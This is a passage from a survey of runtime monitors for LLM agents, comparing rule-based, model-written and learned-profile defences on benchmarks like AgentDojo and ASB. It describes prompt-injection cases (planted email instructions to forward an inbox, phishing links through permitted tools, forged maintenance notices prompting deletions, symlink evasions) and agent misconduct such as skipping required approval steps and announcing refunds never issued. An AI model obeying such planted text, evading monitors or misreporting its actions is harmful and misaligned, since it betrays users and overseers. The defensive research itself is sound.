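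Wang and colleagues tested such rules on live agents. They first gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one hand-written rule per category. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's figure of over 90% seems to exclude two categories in which the agent's programs lacked the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, through as harmless. The test included no harmless coding tasks, so it gives no false positive rate.

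The second agent controlled a household robot. It carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without rules and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In both tests, the dangerous instructions came from the user, so they covered harmful requests but not prompt injection. The researchers had also written the rules to address the kinds of risk in the test data.

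Many business policies concern the sequence of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor for such policies. Under one of its rules, an agent may read an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer who owns that order. The call contains only an order number, so the monitor checks ownership in the shop's records. If a proposed call would break a rule, the monitor makes the model generate a different call.

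Kamath and colleagues ran live agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Models with publicly available weights had an average policy conformance of 38% without a monitor, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C reaches 100% by design, since it rejects every call that breaks its formal rules. Agents also finished slightly more tasks with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 70.6%. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which counts a task as finished only if the agent also followed the policy. Still, the experiment shows that strict rules needn't make an agent less useful when they match the job.

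AEGIS (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a "firewall" for tool calls, relies mostly on misuse detection. It first extracts all the text from a call's arguments, however deeply nested, and treats the call as suspicious if there is too much to extract. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database attacks, password files and phrases typical of prompt injection. Finally, it applies the operator's policies, and it can hold a risky call for a person to review.

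AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries that contained the word OR, which is also common in database attacks. If false alarms were independent, about 21% of harmless 20-call runs would contain at least one. In practice they would probably cluster in agents that query databases. The researchers took the attacks from documented techniques, which are also what the patterns describe, and they acknowledge that the patterns may miss new variants. These measurements used prepared calls, without live agents. (Other researchers have since re-tested AEGIS in work on learned profiles.)

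### A policy for each task

A fixed rule has to permit whatever any legitimate task might need. An email agent sometimes has to send email, so the operator can't forbid sending outright, even though a request to summarise the inbox doesn't require it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a separate policy for each task. The policy lists the permitted tools and conditions on their arguments, and Progent blocks every call the policy doesn't permit, which security engineers call default denial.

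In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. From this request, the model writes a policy that permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes to permit reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to permit posting only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this instruction misleads the model, the model will also propose to permit `send_email`.

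Before any proposal takes effect, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, compares it with the current policy. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* permits. The proposed policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink, whatever an attacker writes. The solver can't tell whether an expansion is legitimate, though. Permitting the Slack post and permitting the forwarded inbox are both expansions. All the solver can do is identify the moment when somebody has to decide.

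Shi and colleagues tested Progent with live agents on AgentDojo, whose 949 attack cases combine attacker goals with 97 user tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the number of completed tasks about the same. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not contribute to the 1.0% result. The reduction came from a model that wrote sensible policies and was rarely misled by attacks. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and human review of every expansion reduced it to 0%.

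Only 6% of updates were expansions, so Shi and colleagues conclude that asking a person to approve them adds little burden. This is encouraging, but the 6% is a share of updates, not tasks, and a user who handles such requests all day may read them less carefully than a reviewer in an experiment. Progent's benefit also depends on the agent's model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

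### When a language model writes the specification

Model-written policies remove most of the labour that limited specifications on Unix, where Bowen and colleagues spent a week on the rules for one program. Enforcement is still deterministic, but the policy being enforced is now a model's judgement of what the task needs. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, point out that nothing guarantees such a policy expresses what the user wanted. A model may leave out a condition, misstate one or invent one.

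Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules and found that some were too loose and others too strict. A rule to protect important configuration files covered only files that had appeared in the examples. Given a vague instruction to avoid unsafe pouring, the model banned a robot from pouring anything, which would also stop it from watering plants. For driving, the model wrote a rule to brake hard for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance.

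Overall, the o1 rules flagged 87% of the risky programs in the coding test and prevented five of eight traffic violations, compared with all eight for hand-written rules. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of about 96% and a recall of 71%. In other words, nearly all of the alarms were right, but the rules missed almost three in ten hazardous plans. (The paper's results table instead gives 96% as the share of hazardous plans that the rules stopped, so the robot result is uncertain.)

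Policies that change during a task have a further weakness, because the model may have to read the attacker's text to write them. Progent avoids this for the initial policy, which the model writes using only the user's request and the list of tools. For later updates, the model first decides whether the policy needs to change, without seeing the tool's result, which limits its exposure. If it decides a change is needed, it then reads the result.

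How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the policy before it takes effect. When a model translates a written policy into formal rules, Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule follows from a requirement. Software can then search the rules for contradictions. These checks are practical for a shop's refund policy, which might stay the same for months, but hardly for a policy that a model writes during a task and replaces one step later. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require a fixed policy before the run and accept that their monitor won't adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

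Progent's results suggest that models write good policies for clear, short requests. But a low average failure rate gives less assurance than a rule a person has reviewed, especially against an attacker who looks for requests for which the model writes bad policies.

### Checking where an argument came from

Ray's experiment illustrated that a tool call alone doesn't show whether the user or a planted instruction caused it. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, therefore keeps a graph of the run. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with links from everything that may have influenced it.

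Operators write FORGE's policies in Datalog, a simple logic language. One of the example rules blocks an action *a* if it sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted input and depends on secret data:

Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*)

This is essentially the "lethal trifecta" written as a rule. The labels pass along the links, so an email based on a summary of a secret file counts as containing secret data, even if several steps separate the email from the file.

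A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so FORGE links each new model message to all the messages the model received. Once the agent has read one untrusted web page, everything it does counts as tainted.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies for dealing with this, using live GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo. The information-flow policy forbids consequential calls once the context contains untrusted content, and forbids sending confidential data to unauthorised recipients. The provenance policy judges individual actions and arguments by checking whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether the recipient or target comes from an acceptable source. Under the provenance policy, an agent that has read an untrusted page can still pay a bill the user asked it to pay. Every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request to the model after each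 batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With a filter that removes unneeded tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| With FORGE's information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

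The two FORGE policies were about equally secure, but agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy. Recording where arguments came from is therefore much more useful if the policy can act on individual arguments. Even so, agents completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks under the provenance policy than with the repeated request alone. Agents complete more tasks with the tool filter, but it lets more attacks through, so the better choice depends on how much damage an attack can do.

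Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested a simpler idea on the same benchmark. Their gateway requires the recipient or other destination of a consequential call to appear in either the user's request or the organisation's directory. For high-risk actions such as deletions, the request must also contain a word that matches the action.

The test replayed the reference calls that AgentDojo supplies for its user tasks and attacker goals, without running an agent. The gateway allowed all the reference calls for 91 of the 97 user tasks. It blocked 523 (89%) of the 588 attack cases that required a call with side effects. The other 361 cases had no suitable calls to replay. The 588 cases provide less evidence than 588 independent cases would, because they repeat only about 25 attacker goals across many user tasks. Three of those goals seem to account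 for nearly all the misses.

The gateway permits one correct way of doing 91 of the 97 tasks, but a live agent may try others, so this figure isn't comparable with the completion rates in the table. The 89% has a similar weakness, since a case counts as blocked if the gateway refuses any of the attacker's reference calls, and a live agent might reach the same goal through other calls. Ali and colleagues acknowledge both points. Replay can also overstate how often attacks would succeed, because it treats every planted instruction as obeyed, whereas live agents ignore many of them.

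### The case for rules outside the model

The main reason to put rules outside the model is that models' refusals are unreliable. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave models forged notices that told them to delete files. GPT-5.5 never complied when the notice was full of words like "override", but it complied in 84% of trials when the notice calmly described routine maintenance. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an automated attacker needed at most 50 queries to find a wording that beat the best prompt-based defence every time. A rule about which files an agent may delete isn't vulnerable to persuasive wording, because the software that applies it examines only the call.

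Leong's external monitor admits a stored record to the model's context only if the record carries a valid code made with a secret key. Before an agent deletes a file, the monitor finds the file's true location and compares it with the directory the agent has permission to change. In 1,350 sandbox trials, the monitor never let an agent delete a file outside this directory.

The monitor ended 750 of these trials before any model ran, because the records were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. In the rest, live models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted directory. Thirty-four of them used symbolic links that a simple comparison of file names would have missed, the same trick that Sekar and colleagues guarded against in their rules for `fingerd`. Leong describes this as a test that deterministic checks work correctly, not as an estimate of how they would fare against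 an attacker who adapts. (These figures come from an October 2026 revision, which corrects the interpretation of the first version's headline results.)

Such checks are also fast enough for an operator to run on every call. AgentSpec took about one to three milliseconds to evaluate its predicates, AEGIS added about eight milliseconds to a typical call, and FORGE usually took less than one millisecond to reach a decision.

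Rules also make alarms easy to explain. Yuan and colleagues traced all six of AEGIS's false positives to one pattern. Ali and colleagues' gateway disrupted six harmless tasks, five of which involved inviting someone to Slack after reading that person's address on a web page. An operator could fix this by letting the agent add such addresses to the directory, but Ali and colleagues warn that an attacker could then get an address added too.

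An explanation can also help the agent. FORGE gives a reason when it refuses a call, and in a test on simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of live agents rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three models did slightly worse. The gain was largest for tasks in which FORGE had blocked a call, which suggests that agents used the refusals to correct their mistakes.

In a separate test without an attacker, agents had to get approval before looking up drug labels. They skipped this step 40 times in 15 runs without FORGE but never managed to skip it with FORGE, and their final answers stayed correct. Fixed rules can therefore catch some of an agent's own misbehaviour as well as subversion by an attacker, provided that somebody has written down the required step.

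### Permitted tools used for the wrong purpose

The developers of these monitors report much the same remaining weakness. In one attack tested in Leong's sandbox, agents already held valid permission for a directory and deleted files there in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor worked correctly each time, because the permission covered those files, but it could not check whether anyone authorized to request the deletions had done so.

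Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no more than the task's own permissions. In one, a seller's web page persuades a shopping agent to choose the seller's product from several valid options. The agent would make the same kind of purchase without the attack, so a policy that permits the task also permits the attack. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have identified these attacks without knowing which tools to trust. A misleading declaration can therefore weaken a policy as well as a contract if a model relies on the declaration to write the policy.

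The attacks that Ali and colleagues' gateway missed are similar. The tool and the destination are acceptable, and only the content serves the attacker. In one attack, the agent sends a phishing link to a real colleague. In others, it adds a calendar event or writes a hotel review.

Ali and colleagues also measured what happens when an operator tries to catch more of these attacks by being stricter. They gave a prototype 2,000 invented requests, some of them attacks, and blocked any request that broke a rule or whose risk score exceeded a threshold:

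| Risk threshold | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

The exact numbers depend on how the researchers generated the requests, so they don't predict the rates for a real agent. But the attacks that got through at a threshold of 75 all used permitted tools on permitted data, and the stricter settings that blocked them also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

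The same weakness limits what attack success rates of around 1% on AgentDojo show. Many of the benchmark's attacks send money or data to a stranger, or need a tool that the user's task doesn't, and good policies stop those. The rates come from fixed attacks that were not tailored to the policy under test. An attacker who knew the policy could choose goals that it permits, such as the phishing link, and would probably succeed more often.

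The same problem arises when an agent misbehaves without an attacker. To prevent the customer-service agent's false refund email, an operator could require a successful refund call before any email that announces a refund, and Agent-C or FORGE could enforce that order. But deciding whether an email announces a refund takes the same fallible judgement as recognising personal data.

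## Tests of profiles learned from an agent's normal tool calls

A tool's declaration does not cover the usual order of calls or their purpose, so an operator who wants to check these has to write the rules. *TraceAegis* argues that writing comprehensive rules takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps. Several researchers therefore record an agent while it does harmless work and let software derive the specification from the record, as Forrest and colleagues did with Unix programs.

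A learned profile can work only if an agent's runs resemble one another. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, expect that they will because operators usually deploy an agent for a particular purpose, such as handling email, and common tasks produce recurring patterns, even though nobody knows in advance everything the agent could do with its tools. Dang makes a narrower assumption and designed Praetor, the best-documented monitor of this kind, for agents with a single role and a small, stable set of tools.

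### How Praetor turns runs into an automaton

Praetor's profile is an automaton. Each state consists of the tool the agent has just called and the names of up to three tools before it. Whenever one state follows another in a recorded run, the software adds a transition between them. The customer-service agent's usual run gives a single path:

```
start
  -> read_ticket      (first call)
  -> write_summary    (after read_ticket)
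  -> send_email       (after read_ticket, write_summary)
```

While the agent works, the monitor tracks its current state. If the profile has a transition for the next call, the call goes through. Otherwise the monitor blocks and logs the call, returns an error and stays in the same state, so the agent can try something else. For example, the profile has no transition straight from `read_ticket` to `send_email`, so if a planted instruction makes the agent try that step, the monitor blocks the email. Two neighbouring states span at most five tools, so the method amounts to sliding a window of five tool names along the run, with added limits on the arguments.

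Those limits belong to transitions, so the same tool can have different limits at different points in a run. The software derives them from the values it recorded there:

| Kind of argument | What the monitor accepts |
|---|---|
| Number | Anything from the smallest to the largest recorded value, with 5% added at each end |
| Choice from a fixed set | Recorded values only |
| Text | Text close enough in meaning to the recorded text |
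| Text in a sensitive field, such as a file path | Recorded values only |

If the recorded refunds ran from $10 to $200, for example, the monitor would accept anything from $9.50 to $210. For text, Dang uses a sentence encoder, a model that converts text into a vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Let **e**ⱼ be the vectors of the recorded texts, **ē** their normalised average and *D* the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors. The monitor accepts a new text with vector **e** if

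*D*(**e**, **ē**) ≤ maxⱼ *D*(**e**ⱼ, **ē**) + 0.05

The most unusual recorded text sets this limit, so one odd email in the record loosens the check for every later email at that point.

The software also removes rare states, by default those with fewer than three recorded onward transitions, because limits learned from a few examples are unreliable. As stated, this rule would also remove the last state of every run, so the software presumably treats endings differently. If the record contains only one or two harmless runs that skip the summary, the profile loses that shortcut and the monitor will block the next reply that takes it. With dozens of such runs, the shortcut stays in the profile, and a subverted agent can use it too.

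The limits on arguments then have to stop the attack. A list of recorded addresses doesn't help an agent that answers new customers, and comparing addresses by meaning helps little, because an address doesn't indicate whether its owner should receive the email.

### Results in structured and open-ended work

Dang took harmless runs from ToolBench, a collection of recorded tool use, and attacks from ASB, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues also tested Progent. For the customer-service agent, which had 15 tools in this test, 400 harmless runs served for training and 100 for testing. The attacks covered five families, with 1,000 attempts per family in each scenario. In three structured scenarios (customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration), the average attack success rates were:

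| Defence | Planted instructions in data | Data theft in several steps | All five families |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 89.5% | 79.0% |
| AEGIS | 12.0% | 35.0% | 12.8% |
| Praetor | 4.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Praetor and AEGIS | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The 12.8% for AEGIS is Dang's own measurement. It is far worse than AEGIS's perfect score on the 48 attacks its developers had prepared, mainly because each call in a multi-step theft can look harmless on its own. The comparison between AEGIS and Praetor somewhat favours Praetor, which had a profile of each agent, while Dang ran AEGIS in its standard configuration, apparently without policies written for these agents.

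A plain list of permitted tools, with no information about their order, would have stopped some of the multi-step thefts that Praetor stopped. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of these thefts failed because the final tool never appeared in the profile. The share was 28% for database administration and 15% for operating-system tasks, where the agent had 45 tools. The remaining attempts used a tool that was in the profile, but at a point in the sequence where the profile did not include it.

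A more serious problem is that the harmless runs and the attacks come from different benchmarks. An ASB run may depart from a ToolBench profile for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as a different usual order of calls or differently worded arguments. Dang measured wrongly blocked tasks only on runs from ToolBench, which also supplied the profile. Testing harmless ASB runs would have shown how much of the low attack success rate comes from recognising attacks and how much from recognising a different benchmark.

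Praetor did worse on open-ended work. The attack success rate was 8.6% for a travel planner with 32 tools and 12.6% for a research agent with 64, about the same as AEGIS's average in the structured scenarios. These agents' behaviour varies more, so their profiles have to permit more transitions. This variation should also cause more false blocks, but the published benign task failure rate covers only the customer-service profile.

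The benign task failure rate was 2.0%, or two failures in 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7.0%. The monitor blocked 12 calls in those runs, about two thirds of them for rare sequences of tools and the rest for an argument slightly outside its limits. With ten times as many recorded runs, the failure rate fell to 0.2%, while the attack success rate stayed low at 2.6%. When each state included five earlier tools instead of three, the failure rate rose to 7.1%, and attacks succeeded only slightly less often, at 2.0%. With one earlier tool, 15% of attacks succeeded.

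Dang also tested attackers who adapted to the monitor. These attackers usually failed, and Dang found that the limits on arguments mattered more than the permitted order of calls.

### What it costs to keep a profile current

A profile describes an agent as it was when someone recorded the profile. Dang replaced a random fifth of the agent's tools without updating the profile, and the failure rate on benign tasks rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. Replacing a different fifth could cause many more failures. For example, if the support agent gets a new version of `send_email` under another name, every run that needs it will fail until someone updates the profile.

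Praetor adds a blocked call to its profile only if a reviewer approves it, and then only at the next scheduled rebuild, perhaps overnight. After one update with 350 approved sequences, the benign task failure rate was 3.8%, still nearly double the original. Dang estimates the labour at 8.75 analyst-hours, which is 90 seconds per sequence. That may be long enough to confirm that a new ticket tool has replaced an old one, but hardly enough to find out why an agent wrote to an unfamiliar address.

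Nine hours is not much time for an agent whose tools change once a year. It would be a burden with outside MCP servers that revise their tools every few weeks, especially for a company with dozens of agents, because each agent needs its own profile. Replacing the sentence encoder also invalidates every text limit, so the operator has to rebuild the profile from the original record.

### Profiles made of smaller units

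An automaton like Praetor's blocks tool calls that come in an unfamiliar order, even when the order doesn't matter. TraceAegis reduces this problem by splitting runs into smaller units. One of its two test agents prepares patients for clinic visits. It looks up valid symptom keywords, uses a triage tool to match them to departments, and fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs the checklists for orthopedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch them in either order.

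From the order of calls in harmless runs, the software assigns each tool to a level. The keyword tool is on the top level, the triage tool on the next, and the 18 departments share the lowest because they appear after triage in varying orders. The software then splits this patient's run into two units:

```
keywords -> triage -> orthopedics
keywords -> triage -> psychiatry
```

Eighteen such units cover every combination of departments. There are 262,143 combinations even if order doesn't count, so no record of complete runs could contain them all.

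A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopedics, the rule for that unit lists both. After a new run ends, the software checks whether its units are familiar, and a language model compares their conditions with the rules. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this comparison even though its tool calls are in a normal order. The monitor also reads the tools' replies, so it can flag a triage tool that recommends psychiatry for back pain. Checks against a declaration miss such faults because the call itself is correct.

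*TraceAegis* reports tests on this agent and on one that submits purchasing requests, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence, and the other half had a familiar sequence but content that didn't fit. When DeepSeek-V3 compared the runs with the profile, it detected 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. Without a profile, it detected 77.7% and 75.7%. The quality of the model also matters, since the smaller Gemma-3-27B detected only 71.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs even with the profile.

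The units contributed most of the benefit. When the researchers had the model summarise complete runs instead, its rules mixed up several medical departments and left out conditions. For the clinic, F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.965 to 0.756. Removing the conditions lowered it only to 0.908.

The published scores imply about 10 false alarms in 300 harmless clinic runs and 21 in 300 harmless purchasing runs, or false positive rates of 3.3% and 7%. Nearly all the alarms in the test were correct, but half of the test runs were abnormal. If one run in 50 were abnormal, only about 37% of the clinic alarms and 21% of the purchasing alarms would be correct.

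TraceAegis is also one of the few such monitors tested against attacks by a company's own security testers. They attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities, and in some runs they made it write its report before it had checked its findings. The monitor flagged 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, or 94.3%. This shows that the method can work on logs from a production system. However, TraceAegis reports no false positive rate for this test, and the agent's five fixed stages make its behavior unusually regular.

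### Where each argument came from

Agent-Sentry's profile covers where arguments come from as well as the order of calls. When the agent's model proposes a call, it must also report whether each value came from the user's request, a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or an untrusted source such as an incoming email. The software uses these reports to build a provenance graph that links each call to the request and the earlier results that supplied its arguments.

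Agent-Sentry gets more precise links than FORGE's graph by having the model report where each value came from. A planted instruction may already have manipulated the model, so the software also searches earlier untrusted results for each value, in case the model wrongly attributes it to the user. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that such checks reduce reliance on the model's reports but do not remove it.

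A proposed action then goes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier made of many small decision trees estimates from 17 features how likely the call is to be malicious. The features include the number of preceding calls and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. The classifier allows the call if the estimate is below 33%, blocks it at 66% or above, and otherwise passes it on.
2. A list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from past harmless runs settles some of the unclear cases. A call with known values from trusted sources may proceed.
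3. A language model judges the rest by comparing the call with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the bill lists an account number the agent has never used. The classifier and the list can't settle this case, because an attacker's account number would also come from the file. The judge allows the payment if the number is part of an ordinary bill and blocks it if the number comes from a sentence that gives the agent instructions. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that a convincing fake invoice could get past the judge.

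The classifier learns from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, so Agent-Sentry is partly a misuse detector. To get enough examples, Sequeira and Iqbal had a language model write 757 new tasks for seven agents from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. They also built a version that replaces the classifier with combinations of 11 hand-made detectors. They tested both versions on recorded runs, so the results measure how many runs each version would have interrupted, not how many tasks a live agent would have finished.

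| Version | Training runs | Test runs | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | New tasks | Other new tasks | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Classifier | New tasks | Original tasks | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Detectors | New tasks | Original tasks | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Detectors | Original tasks | Held-out original runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Detectors | Original tasks | The same runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |

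The figures in the paper's abstract come from the last row. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that this is a fair comparison with Progent, whose policies also draw on the whole benchmark. But testing a profile on the runs it was learned from can't show how it handles new ones. The row above is a better guide to performance on new runs.

The drop from 96.4% to 64.4% is more revealing, because the agents, tools and stored data stayed the same. The biggest change was in how users phrased their requests. Users in the new tasks usually state at least one important detail, such as the account to pay, while those in the original tasks tend to leave all such details to a file or an email. The details of a legitimate payment then come from the same sources as those of an attack. The original tasks also contain some sequences that the new ones lack. Together these differences raised the false positive rate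 per run from 3.6% to 35.6%.

Even the 96.8% probably overstates the classifier's performance, because it may have trained on the same attacks it was tested on. The new tasks reuse the 63 attacker goals of the original benchmarks, and the split between training and test runs separated users' tasks but apparently not those goals.

The language model did nearly as well without the other checks, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks on the new tasks. The profile's main benefit there was speed. The full system needed the model for only 3.1% of decisions, which cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Sequeira and Iqbal also prefer to minimize their reliance on the model because attackers may be able to manipulate it. The model's results depended heavily on its prompt. With an untuned prompt, it allowed 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of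 attacks.

### What the content of calls adds

A monitor that reads only metadata, such as tool names, would need less computation and be more private than one that reads arguments and replies. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared attack detection using metadata with detection using content on finished MCP sessions. The metadata consisted of each tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of its arguments and the length of its reply. The content consisted of sentence-encoder vectors for the arguments and replies.

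Zavrak reports results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks, a neural network scored 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. Most attacks in this data change the content of the calls and replies but not the choice of tools, so the metadata hardly reflect them.

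The metadata result looks much better if the data are split carelessly. In the usual random split, sessions from the same task can end up in both the training and the test set. Zavrak compared this with a split that keeps tasks apart:

| What the detector reads | Random split | Tasks kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Because different tasks use different tools, a random split lets a detector learn which tasks mostly appear in attacked sessions and recognise them by their tools, without learning anything about attacks. Content-based detectors also benefited from this shortcut, but less.

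A later study, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), suggests that shared tools matter more than shared tasks. It used AgentDrift, a benchmark in which all tasks in a field, such as banking, use the same tools, and found almost no loss in performance when training and test tasks were kept separate. A detector that only counted tool calls scored 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. Testers should therefore check whether the test data contain new tools as well as new tasks.

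Zavrak's best detector, a standard set of decision trees applied to the content vectors, scored 0.975 and beat the neural networks designed to model how calls connect. Warrender and colleagues likewise found on Unix that the choice of what to observe mattered more than the method of analysis. But at its standard threshold, the detector flagged 7% of harmless sessions. On a second benchmark, with subtler attacks and only two or three calls in a typical session, the best score was 0.784.

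Results also varied by type of attack. In one test run, a neural network detected 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and replies, but only 37% of the 57 that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path or identifier with another barely changes the vector.

The harmless RAS-Eval sessions come from eight language models, but the attacked sessions all come from a single model, so a content-based detector may partly be detecting that model's style rather than the attacks. Zavrak found that metadata don't identify the model, but notes that the content might.

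### From benchmark runs to real users

The harmless runs in all these tests came from benchmarks or from tasks that researchers or language models wrote. Real users phrase requests badly, change their minds and ask for things that nobody expected. Hofmeyr and colleagues' scripted print jobs on Unix likewise missed most of what happened in real printing. A change in how users delegate details was enough to make Agent-Sentry's monitor interrupt a third of harmless runs, which suggests that agents may be just as sensitive to how people use them. The published false positive rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

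Attacks are also far too common in the test data. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, including those of the four systems above, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples wherever a test set mixed them with harmless runs. None of the evaluations varied that share. In Abbasi and colleagues' own tests, one simple detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. At the same attack rate, 11.7% of alarms would be right if all harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if all of them were the deliberately difficult kind in AgentDrift.

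To simulate changing tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid some tool names from trained detectors. The score of a detector that read the sequence of tools fell from 0.936 with every name known to 0.674 with none, while a simpler detector that ignored names stayed at 0.830. The detectors that were best on familiar tools lost their lead once about half the calls went to unknown ones. Randomly hiding names during training solved much of this problem.

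The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift also failed to transfer to another benchmark, AgentDojo, where they all scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. A text-based detector trained on AgentDojo itself reached 0.996, but this was because at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. A detector can therefore get a nearly perfect score just by recognising those phrases.

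This evidence comes from the researchers' own detectors and is more relevant to general-purpose classifiers like Zavrak's than to Praetor. An operator builds a new Praetor profile from each agent's recorded runs, so the profile only has to fit later runs of the same agent. Nobody has measured how well Praetor profiles do this with real users.

One method in the same study, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It is a published prompt that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request, and it needs no training runs. It scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with a Llama model. Comparing an action with the user's request may therefore generalise better than comparing it with past runs. But Abbasi and colleagues calculate that only about 10% of its alarms would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 32% on AgentDojo but 5% on AgentDrift.

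### The need for a clean record

As on Unix, an attack in the training record becomes permitted behaviour. Dang assumes a record without attacks and recommends making it in an isolated test environment with carefully chosen requests, because a patient attacker could influence a record of live work. But a record made this way lacks real users' odd requests, which the profile needs to contain. A record of live work can include both those requests and attacks. Removing rare states gives some protection against a single stray attack, but it also blocks rare legitimate work.

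Someone also has to check the recorded runs. Dang found that 5,000 runs gave far fewer false blocks than 500. The estimate for updates implies 90 seconds per sequence, and at that rate a person would need about 125 hours to check 5,000 runs. Learning a profile thus replaces much of the work of writing rules with reviewing runs. Each later update needs the same care, because a reviewer who approves a malicious call by mistake permits it from then on.

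The record is a privacy risk too, especially if it includes the content that detection depends on. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models guess personal attributes of invented users from their tool calls alone. The guesses were right 26% of the time, compared with 18% without the calls. This modest gain came mainly from arguments and replies, and it grew when the models could link several sessions by the same user. An operator who stores thousands of complete runs for training would make such links easy.

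A profile can include the agent's own misbehaviour even when the recorded runs contain no attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal count a run as harmless if it contains no planted instruction and the agent completed the user's task. An agent can meet both conditions and still do something its operator wouldn't want, such as reading unneeded files. If a support agent regularly told customers about refunds it had never issued, that sequence would become part of its profile. A monitor like Praetor might then miss the false messages and raise an alarm when the agent started issuing the refunds.

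## Unix intrusion detectors tested on running agents

Praetor and similar monitors apply ideas from host intrusion detection to tool calls. Chen and colleagues tested the host detectors themselves, including STIDE, on Linux machines where an agent was working. They wanted to find out whether such detectors can protect the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings.

### Files that the agent may rewrite

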